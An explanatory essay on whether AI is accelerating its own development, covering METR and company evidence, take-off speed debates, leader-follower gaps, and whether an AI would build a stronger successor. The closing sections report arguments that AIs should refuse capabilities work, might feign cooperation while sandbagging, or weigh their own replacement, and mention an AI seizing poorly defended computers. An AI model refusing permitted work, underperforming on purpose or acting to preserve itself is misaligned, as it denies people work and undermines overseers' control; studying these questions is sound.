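| 1.4 times | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 times | 9 | 5.1 |
| 3 times | 25 | 12 |

So if progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included all developers, the required speed-up is between two and three, which is close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code.

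The third step could also be too low. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research rather than half. With that weight, the speed-up in methods has to be cubed instead of squared, and a doubling of overall progress would require labor to be 11 to 27 times as productive. A result that high probably means one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, Anthropic may have greatly increased its compute for experiments, in which case less of the speed-up would have to come from more productive labor. METR ruled out growth in training compute as a cause, but that doesn't rule out growth in compute for experiments.

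Cotra's allowance for harder ideas in the fourth step is rough. In the earlier example from Jones's model, each doubling of efficiency takes 32% longer than the last if effort stays the same. Keeping up the pace would take 1.32², or 1.74, times as much labor for every doubling that efficiency was ahead of its old schedule. One extra doubling would turn a range of 4 to 9 into one of 7 to 16.

Cotra notes that the result matches reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Those reports came from informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. The match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because employees answering a quick poll may well have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. Cotra's tenfold figure means that research benefits as much as if everyone did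 everything ten times faster, including thinking and talking to colleagues.

The evidence makes it plausible that AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic three- to tenfold, though the upper part of that range depends on redacted data. People still direct the research. The evidence also bears on the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, because that calculation predates METR's result and assumed only a fourfold gain. It found a gain of 9% per index point, while the loop needed 15%.

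### Where the acceleration is hard to find

If AI makes researchers several times as productive, the effect should show up outside one company. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for it in public records and found very uneven results.

The rise was sharpest in computer security. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026, of which AI found at least 18. Progress in mathematics also accelerated somewhat, though this was hard to measure. In 2026, AI helped settle all or part of three problems from well-known lists of open questions. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to one of them, the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions can be reversed.

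The records closest to AI research showed no clear change. Cunningham and Rush collected seven series on the efficiency of algorithms, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. Progress did not accelerate in any of them as it did in the security figures. AI systems had made five of the improvements to the language-model record, and these accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. Stockfish's contributors credited a language model in only one change to the main code, and that change made the program 0.6% faster.

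METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", because in some experiments AI had improved on the best known solution to every optimization problem that researchers tried. One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on searching for security flaws, while nobody has much reason to spend as much on Stockfish. Another is that AI companies have every reason to keep cheaper ways of training models secret, so the public record would miss the discoveries that matter most for a successor chain. A third is that AI really is less useful for this kind of work, which would make rapid take-off less likely. The public data can't rule out this third explanation.

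AI systems also look less capable in tests of complete pieces of work than on benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. No model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

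How the models failed in that test matters more here than the averages. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to identify the most important findings, and rated their own output above better human work. A person directing the model can correct all of these faults, so the model could still raise productivity a lot. The faults would be much more damaging in a chain without people. For example, a model that overrates its own work is a poor judge of whether its successor has improved.

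Much of this pattern fits Salvaggio's view that recent gains depend on answers a computer can check. A computer can test whether a security flaw works or verify a formal proof, but nobody can check in the same way whether a line of research was worth pursuing. METR's estimate has the same limit, because it covers "well-specified tasks" that a program or another model can grade. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, roughly half of the code changes that passed one popular software benchmark's tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers.

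There are two reasons not to read too much into these failures. Epoch AI tested public models, while Anthropic's researchers use stronger ones. Benchmarks are also becoming less able to measure further progress. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving and becoming harder to measure.

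### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading companies have reported specific cases where their models helped make AI cheaper to train or run. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses Gemini models to propose programs and keeps the ones that score well. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini's training uses constantly. According to figures METR quotes from the announcement, this made that code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

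The loop is real, since Gemini models helped speed up the training of Gemini models. But a large improvement to one component can have little effect on the whole. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if this saved 1% of total training time, the code took up only about 5% of that time to begin with. Even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that 5%. An agent would need to find many such improvements, in different parts of the process, to make training twice as fast.

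In a later example, OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that guesses the next few words so that the large model only has to check them. The speculator and related improvements raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. With a gain like that, a company can run about 15% more AI researchers on the same number of chips.

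OpenAI has also published a record of how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining, tested on a fixed set of data from the company's codebase. The measure is log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

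This change is sharper than the one in Anthropic's index. It also comes from a different company and a different kind of measurement, so METR's result is less likely to be an accident of one firm's benchmarks. The measure doesn't show what caused the change. Larger training runs would also lower it, and OpenAI has not published the compute behind each model alongside these scores. Kaplan also notes that the measure excludes reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

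### What people still do

The table divides up the work of one generation as it stands at Anthropic, the company with the fullest public evidence.

| Part of the work | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Suggest next steps and propose experiments | Set the goals and abandon dead ends |
| Writing code | Write most of it | Direct it and review it |
| Running experiments | Design, run and repeat them toward a set goal | Choose the goal and how to score it |
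| Training the main models | Speed up code and repair failures | Make the most important contributions |
| Judging results | Check code and grade work sessions | Decide which results to trust |

The repairs can be difficult. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. On the most open-ended tasks of this kind, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded.

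As AI takes over more of the work, the tasks left to people can become the bottleneck. Anthropic expects this to happen with code review if Claude writes code faster than its engineers can read it, and the company already has Claude do part of the reviewing. When Anthropic ran the automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. The tool would have missed the other two-thirds, which is why people still do some of the reviewing.

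Anthropic argues that AI would speed up its own development even if it never acquired good research judgment, because each researcher could direct far more work. This is plausible, but the time researchers spend setting direction limits the gain. If direction-setting takes up 5% of a researcher's time and AI does the rest instantly, the researcher can get through at most 20 times as much work. To exceed that limit, AI has to take over some of the direction-setting too, where the evidence of improvement is weakest.

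All of this resembles a successor chain much more than a seed AI. Many instances of existing models work with people to produce a new model, which replaces the old one in the next round. Single agents running loops of experiments are part of this process, but the large gains have come from new training runs. No published evidence shows a leading model rewriting its own weights and continuing as the same system. The chain is still incomplete because AI systems lack autonomy in the steps that matter most.

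### When might AI do all of it?

People who follow this evidence closely disagree by several years about when AI will no longer need human researchers, and they use different milestones.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's model | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI fully trains its successor | Over 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
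| Benjamin Todd, writer on AI | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | Near full automation | Plausibly the end of 2027 |

Kwa's forecast appears in METR's *Notes*, and Clark gave his to Axios. Todd's dates, which Mowshowitz quotes, come from extending a trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation. Cotra goes further and calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation.

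The later forecasts give earlier dates, and recent surprises have mostly been that progress was faster than expected. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In July, Kwa thought that AI might double the pace of research "in the next year or so", and by October METR estimated that the speedup was close to that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted. Extending a trend in automation also assumes that the remaining 10% of the work is no harder to automate than the previous 10%. If choosing good research problems turns out to be much harder to train than writing code, the trend will flatten just before the milestone that a successor chain needs.

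Researchers were already divided before these results. Severin Field interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

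Seventeen participants described a similar route to automation. AI would first help with programming, then handle parts of the research under human direction, and finally run complete research cycles. Development has roughly followed that order since, and the industry is now somewhere in the second stage. The participants disagreed about what would follow. Those at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did, perhaps because they had better information or because believers tend to join such companies.

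The sample can't show how common these views are, because only about one in seven of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the researchers found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Seventeen participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal use or for governments. Outsiders already needed data on unreleased models to see the full acceleration at Anthropic, so the public may learn that AI has taken over the last human steps only some time after it happens.

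## Would one system pull ahead, or would many advance together?

A fast take-off could leave one system or company far ahead of everyone else, or the gains could spread so quickly that the whole industry speeds up together. The path to take-off may not determine which happens, though self-rewriting seems to favor the first outcome and a successor chain the second. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated a similar question in 2008, in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias.

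### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. According to *Setting the Stage* (Hanson, 2008), their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that different AIs would find it hard to share what they learned. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it. Even if they run the same source code, their later thoughts about apples are in effect in different languages. Two AIs with different designs would have even more trouble. He observed that people writing AI programs in 2008 didn't buy knowledge from other programs, because it was easier to start again from the data. Improvements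 to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade, because an AI could install a better algorithm in itself far more easily than it could sell the algorithm to an AI with a different design. The gains would therefore stay with the AI that made them and compound.

He also doubted that an economy of specialized AIs could form. He argued that an AI that matched people at biology research would need to plan, form hypotheses and handle abstractions, and that those abilities would let it learn many other jobs too.

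Hanson drew on the history of technology, in which new technologies tend to appear in many styles (some early cars ran on steam, for example) and then settle on one standard design. Firms then compete on small variations, and anyone who keeps an odd design loses the benefit of what everyone else is developing. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modular ones. If AIs improved mainly by accumulating content, and most developers followed common standards, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Hanson also expected leaks to limit a leader's advantage, and suggested that developers who feared losing the race could exchange shares in one another's projects.

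The dispute depended heavily on how much of AI comes down to a few deep insights about architecture. Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. He guessed that a takeover would require about sixty doublings. To fit them into a week, as he understood Yudkowsky to expect, an AI would have to double its capability every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky replied that it might take years to push an AI to the critical point, and that his core argument would still hold if take-off lasted two years.

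Hanson portrayed Yudkowsky as expecting a small team of geniuses to work out the architecture. Yudkowsky rejected this portrayal. He most feared that programmers with only partial insight would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly until it understood its own design.

Yudkowsky took the obvious flaws in human thinking as a sign that an AI could go well beyond us just by correcting them. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. The flaws show that there is room for improvement, but they aren't evidence that the improvements are easy to find, let alone that one project would find most of them.

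In his best reply, Yudkowsky granted that AIs might share everything with one another, but said people still couldn't install the improvements in their own brains. He pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group wouldn't race ahead of us. "Widely shared" improvements could therefore be shared among AI systems and their owners, with few reaching anyone else.

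In 2013, Yudkowsky restated the disagreement as a question about how easily improvements spread from one AI project to another. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries had already produced. Our ancestors, by contrast, pulled further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. An AI project that falls behind might catch up by adopting the leader's improvements, as China did, or it might have no access to them and fall further behind, as chimpanzees did.

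Developments since then have supported Hanson's view on standards. Nearly all leading language models are variations on the transformer, and developers use many of the same tools, datasets and papers. In 2013, Yudkowsky had already admitted that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and said this had moved him significantly toward taking Hanson's scenario seriously.

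Yudkowsky was right about generality, since the same models now write code, prove theorems and answer questions about biology. Hanson expected emulations of human brains to come first, which now looks unlikely. Pretraining also comes close to creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, which Hanson called "pure fantasy". But that data is largely human writing, which fits his claim that an AI would need to inherit much of what people had already worked out.

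### Would a merely good AI come first?

Brain emulation was central to Hanson's forecasts, so its slow progress weakened them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for a gradual take-off and argued for it without relying on emulation.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, observes that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Someone will therefore have an AI that is good at improving AI before anyone has one that is excellent at it. The good one would already transform the world, so growth would speed up before the excellent one existed. Christiano calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow take-off would be fast by current standards, since doubling in four years requires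 growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate.

This matters for concentration because it changes the competition the leader faces. Suppose a company builds an AI that makes its research five times as fast. It would move five times as fast as rivals with no useful AI, but only two and a half times as fast as rivals that already have last year's kind of AI, which doubles the pace of research. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by the autumn of 2026 while people still directed the research, which fits Christiano's argument well, though it is a single case.

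Gradual progress can still be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reviews a forecast by Tom Davidson, who expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected AI that greatly surpassed people to follow within another year. Christiano himself gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

The main objection is that an ability can be almost useless until the last piece is in place. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online discussion, Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may have far less than 95% of the ability. His favorite example was human evolution. Our brains are anatomically similar to those of chimpanzees and only a few times larger, but chimpanzees have built no civilization. In *Hard Takeoff* he took this as weak evidence that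 general intelligence has a critical threshold, though he conceded that many separate adaptations had had time to build up.

Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so it is no surprise they are bad at it. Once our ancestors began to benefit from culture and tools, selection changed direction and the ability improved quickly. AI companies have been trying to improve the useful abilities all along, so they are much less likely to overlook a small change with an enormous effect, although they still could.

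Steady progress can also carry a system across a threshold, without a sudden insight. If a project has 20 steps that must all go right, increasing an AI's reliability on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from 12% to 82%. That improvement turns a system that needs constant supervision into one that can mostly work alone, and a company could achieve it within one or two generations of AI systems.

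*Hard Takeoff* describes another kind of jump, in which an AI suddenly gets far more hardware, perhaps by renting computing power on a huge scale or taking over poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky contrasted the fivefold growth of our ancestors' brains over five million years with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Such a jump was more plausible for the small project he imagined, which ran on a thousand processors. The companies that build today's leading models already have some of the world's largest computing clusters, and none could easily find five thousand times as much hardware. A company could still move a large share of its chips from serving customers to research overnight.

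Thresholds make a take-off less gradual, but they don't by themselves make it less widely shared. If several companies are a few months apart on the same smooth trend, they will all cross a threshold within a few months of each other. How far the leader pulls ahead in that time depends on how fast it is improving by then.

### Many workers with one design

Present systems partly match both sides of the 2008 debate. A company that runs 100,000 copies of its best model has a large workforce that resembles Hanson's crowd, with copies that divide up the work, check one another and pass on results. But the copies all share one set of weights, which the company owns and can replace all at once, so their design and ownership look like Yudkowsky's single project.

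Yudkowsky made an exception to his argument about sharing for AIs "deliberately designed to carry out this kind of trading" within a family that shares the same code. Copies of a language model can share improvements more easily still, because they all read and write ordinary language and can all adopt a new scaffold or new weights immediately. Because companies also keep their best methods secret from one another, improvements spread almost instantly inside a company and more slowly outside it. This is close to the situation that Yudkowsky thought would let one project pull ahead. In 2013 he used the word "agency" for whatever drives an intelligence explosion, so that it would cover a well-coordinated group as well as a single mind.

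Yudkowsky did think that one big mind would beat many small ones. *Hard Takeoff* argues that four chimpanzees together don't match one human, although a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. He also thought that a thousand scientists who had between them read every paper in a field would not match one superscientist who had read them all and could connect them directly.

Much recent work on agents, including Drexler's later essay, gives more weight to interaction. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine did far better than a single line of self-edits, and the four Athanor agents got a better model by combining their separate results. But one company can own every participant in an interacting system, so these results are not evidence that the benefits will be widely shared. A company that relies on copies of one model also gets less of the variety that Hanson expected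 from many independent firms.

### Knowledge that no single company holds

Some of the knowledge behind AI is spread across organizations, and copying a model can't bring it together. Nvidia designs many of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands to print the finest patterns, and ASML relies on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Each company has practical knowledge that its engineers have built up over decades and never fully written down. An AI company with a large lead in software would still have to buy from these suppliers, who also sell to its rivals.

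Money limits the leader too. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company that ordered a trillion dollars' worth of computing for 2027 would go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late. The essay argues that companies must get people to use their models to justify the cost of training, and that courts, regulators and slow-moving customers all take time. In its example, an AI told to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease might pay other AI systems to build a data center, mine the metals and supply the power, but it would still need permits, land and clinical evidence.

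These are good reasons to doubt that one project could quickly dominate the physical economy, but they count much less against a lead in software. A company can run a successor chain for several generations on chips it already has, without its suppliers needing to learn anything new. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI avoids relying on suppliers by inventing molecular manufacturing, which would let it build its own hardware. Without such a shortcut, a software lead would take years to become a hardware lead.

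Knowledge of how to train models spreads more easily than knowledge of how to make chips. Employees change jobs, researchers publish, and other developers can train their models on the output of a stronger public model. This last method works only while the leader keeps releasing its best models.

### How far behind are the followers?

The gap between leaders and followers is small by historical standards. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. In another of its estimates, the average lag is three months. The leading developers of closed models are even closer to each other, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch AI's index.

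*How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to real ability. All of these figures also compare only publicly released models. If a company uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it, a competitor three months behind the released version is five months behind the model the company is using to build the next generation.

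A three-month lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If the leader and the follower both progress four times as fast as before and stay three months apart, the follower will trail by what used to be a year's progress. On Epoch AI's index, a three-month lag has recently meant a gap of about 7 points. At four times the speed, the gap would be about 28 points, well above the 16 that separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

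Whether the lag stays at three months depends on when the follower speeds up. Suppose the leader's pace quadruples today and the follower is three months behind. The table shows three possibilities after one year.

| When the follower's pace quadruples | Gap, in progress at the old rate | Lag in time |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the leader's | 3 months | About 3 weeks |
| Three months later, when it reaches the same level | 12 months | 3 months |
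| Not within the year | 39 months | Nearly 10 months |

The top row would apply if the speed-up came from a public model or a published method that both companies could use at once. The middle row applies to a company that speeds up only after building its own equivalent model. The bottom row could describe a follower that had the right model but too few chips to run many copies of it.

If progress kept accelerating, a rival that stayed a fixed time behind the leader would fall further and further behind in ability. Ord warns that RSI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In the most extreme case that Yudkowsky described in 2013, a seven-day lead is enough for one AI to shut down or restrict every competitor.

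A small lead is much less decisive if each generation takes a long time. With month-long generations, a rival seven days behind would have a matching model for about three weeks out of every four, while a rival three months behind would always be three generations behind. A useful measure of a lead is therefore the follower's lag divided by the generation time. This ratio rises as generations get shorter, even if the follower copies each advance just as quickly, so a minimum generation time would give followers some protection.

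The gap could widen even without a strong feedback loop. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed companies could pull ahead through reinforcement learning that uses feedback directly from their users. He also stresses that investment follows revenue. Both advantages grow with the number of customers, so they favor whoever is already ahead.

A successor chain therefore doesn't guarantee a gradual or widely shared take-off. One company could run the whole chain in its own data centers, with copies of an unreleased model doing the research, and leave everyone else in the bottom row of the table. Self-rewriting doesn't have to concentrate progress in one company, because a better scaffold is only a set of text files. If its developer publishes them, every rival with a similar model can use them the same day.

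## Would an AI choose to build something stronger than itself?

A company can set its AI systems to work on a stronger model, but a capable system might act on goals of its own, which could lead it to help or to hold back. Having a goal here means only that a system acts as if it had one. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the obstacle most likely to stop a chain of successors. Most accounts of AI risk instead assume that a capable AI would try to become more capable whatever its goal.

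### Why improvement helps with almost any goal

A program whose only goal is to win at chess would win more games with a better search algorithm or more computing power. Much the same is true of a program that designs drugs or trades shares. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Nick Bostrom later defended a broader version, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal (LessWrong Wiki, *Basic AI drives*).

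Omohundro also expected almost all such systems to protect their goals from change. A drug-designing program that came to prefer trading shares would design fewer drugs, so the change would be bad for its present goal. These two tendencies conflict if becoming more capable might alter the system's goals.

### Salib's reply

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the conflict would usually make an AI hold back. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that a stronger AI would threaten its weaker maker for the same reasons it would threaten people. A very capable system can have almost any goal, power and resources help with almost any goal, and it is hard to give a more capable system exactly the goals its maker intends. These reasons apply whether the maker is a human or an AI. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes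 the same argument.

In Salib's first case, the two systems have separate goals. An AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and realizes its mistake when the new system starts dismantling the first AI's hardware. Copying the paper-clip goal into the new system may not help. If each system aims to maximize the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same metal, and the stronger one will win.

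In the second case, both systems are scored on the same measure, so neither gains at the other's expense. The AI could build a second system on these terms, or it could retrain itself to become the stronger system. But a trained system may not care about the measure that trained it, a problem called goal misgeneralization. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were always scarce. It learned to value the keys themselves, so when researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

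The paper-clip maker could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its training rewarded it for bending metal into clips, and it came to value bending. A stronger version trained on the same measure might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The new version would do better on the shared measure, but the original would regard the casting as a waste of metal.

Salib thinks that an AI gains little by editing itself instead of building a separate system. The AI can copy the measure its developers used in training, but its actual goals are spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret. Retraining could change those goals, and the resulting system would have no reason to change them back.

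Whether a particular AI would hold back depends on its ability to improve itself, see the risk in doing so, and align the stronger system, or ensure that it shares the first AI's goals. Salib considers the different orders in which an AI could gain these abilities.

| Order of arrival | What the AI would do | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improve for a while, then pause until it can align the result | Moderate |
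| Improve, align, see the risk | Improve without a pause | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Wait until it can align the result | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Wait until it can do both | Low |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improve as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects the easiest ability to arrive first, which leads to the third row. An AI that deliberately improves itself must already understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might pursue them differently, which is enough to see the risk. Alignment is hardest because few of the many ways to build a strong system produce an aligned one. People fit this pattern too. Most of us can understand the danger, a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say."

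Salib thinks the dangerous-looking scenario in the last row is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. In that case, people should be able to solve alignment soon too. This assumes that alignment is about as hard for an AI as it is for us.

A bigger weakness in Salib's argument is the claim that an improver must understand its own goals. The agent in Autoresearch improved a model's training code without needing any view about its own future. Salib accepts that people might use such narrow systems to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger, but doesn't count it as self-improvement. He makes a similar exception for people who run millions of cooperating human-level AIs to reach superhuman ability. Together, these exceptions cover much of what a company would do in a successor chain, so his argument is mainly about an AI that acts on its own initiative.

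### Is it safer for an AI to change itself?

An AI might find it easier to preserve its goals by extending its own abilities than by creating a new kind of mind. This suggestion appears in a forum thread, started by the user truepath, about whether an intelligent enough AI would refuse to improve itself for fear that its goals would change. A commenter on David Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* gives some reasons. An AI as good as a top human researcher could choose its own study material and grow more capable in a direction it approved of. It would also know which methods had produced it, and since those methods had already yielded one system with its goals, small variations on them would probably yield others much like it. The commenter thinks that a lead of a few months over rivals would give the AI enough time for careful self-improvement, which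 is slower.

The risk depends on what the AI changes. Rewriting a scaffold leaves the weights alone, so the goals stored in them should survive. Fine-tuning puts those goals at some risk, and training a new model from scratch has to produce them again. Rewriting the scaffold is the safest of these changes, but the plateaus in the scaffold experiments suggest that it also has the least room for improvement.

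Salib considers two other cautious options. An AI could make exact copies of itself, which would start with identical goals. But if the goal refers to the system that holds it, such as "maximize the metal that I bend", every copy is a competitor. Large groups, such as corporations and governments, also often act in ways their members don't want. The other option is faster hardware, which Salib considers relatively low-risk. However, the AI might have to build a chip factory, and people would have a good chance of noticing. A very large increase in speed might also change what the AI values.

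Even small risks add up over many edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of changing the AI's goals unacceptably, the chance that at least one of 50 edits did so would be about 40%. The AI could check itself after each edit, but the version doing the checking would already have been changed by earlier edits. An AI that builds a separate successor remains unchanged while it judges the result, though this protects its goals only if it keeps running and can reject the successor. So self-modification is safer for the AI only when the changes are small and few.

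### Trusting a stronger reasoner

An AI can't be sure of a stronger system just by predicting its behavior. Soares and Fallenstein point out in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* that if an agent could work out everything its successor would do, the successor wouldn't be any smarter than the agent. The agent has to rely on more general reasoning. But an agent that relies on formal proof can't use the obvious argument that its successor's reasoning must be sound because its own is sound and the successor reasons in much the same way.

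Suppose a robot controls a dam and opens a gate only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the town downstream will stay dry. It considers handing control to a faster robot with the same axioms and the same rule. The old robot can prove that the new one will open a gate only if a proof of safety exists. But it also needs to prove that if such a proof exists, the town will in fact stay dry. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that the old robot can prove this only if it can already prove that the town will stay dry.

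In symbols, let □P mean "the axioms prove P". Löb's theorem is that if the axioms prove □P → P, they also prove P. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let L be a sentence equivalent to □L → P. Any system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains such a sentence.
2. If the axioms prove L, they prove □L → P. They also prove □L, because a system of this kind can confirm its own proofs. Together these give a proof of P, so □L → □P.
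3. By assumption, □P → P. Combining this with step 2 gives □L → P.
4. That is L itself, so the axioms prove L. This gives □L, and step 3 then gives P.

Since P can be anything, a robot that trusted every proof from its own axioms could prove that 0 = 1, or that opening the gate during a flood was safe.

The old robot could safely approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a strong system can prove that some weaker ones are sound. But that successor could approve only an even weaker one, so the chain would lose reasoning power with each generation. Researchers who study "tiling agents" look for designs that avoid this loss. A property tiles if an agent that has it would not choose to remove it from later versions, so it repeats across versions like tiles on a floor.

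An agent that edits itself faces the same obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) notes that such an agent can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. One way around this is to let the new reasoner prove things but not act on them. For a self-modifying machine, that could mean putting some of its code off limits. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same obstacle arises in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and presents two logics that avoid it.

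Löb's theorem would be a serious problem for an agent that insisted on proof, as the Gödel machine does, but AI companies rely on tests and accept some risk. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches proofs that such agents would have no reason to prefer modifying themselves, though only under strong assumptions. In one version, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in advance, so it never has to trust a decision that it hasn't made yet. In another, the agent decides as it goes along, but the proof assumes that its separate decisions fit together well, an assumption the paper calls "bold and unjustifiable". The theory therefore explains why an agent can't be certain about a stronger successor, but it doesn't show that the agent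 would refuse to build one if the odds were good.

### Would reluctance stop the chain?

Companies decide to train the next model, so an AI's reluctance matters only if it can refuse to help or do the work badly. Manheim thinks AIs should refuse, because they are building their own replacements and companies usually discard old models. But Manheim concedes that a company could punish refusal, or keep trying until it got a willing system. If each version had a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten would cooperate. An AI might instead pretend to cooperate while working badly. That would be harder to detect than refusal, but the company could switch to another model if the AI's successors stopped improving.

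An AI that expects to be replaced also has less to lose. Suppose it has a 10% chance of achieving its goal if it stays as it is, while a stronger successor with the same goal would have an 80% chance. Suppose also that a successor with different goals would achieve nothing the AI values. Building one is then worthwhile if the chance that it shares the goal is above

10/80 = 12.5%

If the company is going to retire the AI within months, the AI's own chance of success might be only 1%, which would lower the threshold to 1.25%. Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that could otherwise continue undisturbed, an option companies rarely give their models.

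An AI might not care about its own continuation. If its only goal is to do its assigned work well, and that work is to train a better model, it has no reason to see the result as a rival. Salib himself accepts that an AI might be glad to be replaced by a successor that fully shared its goals.

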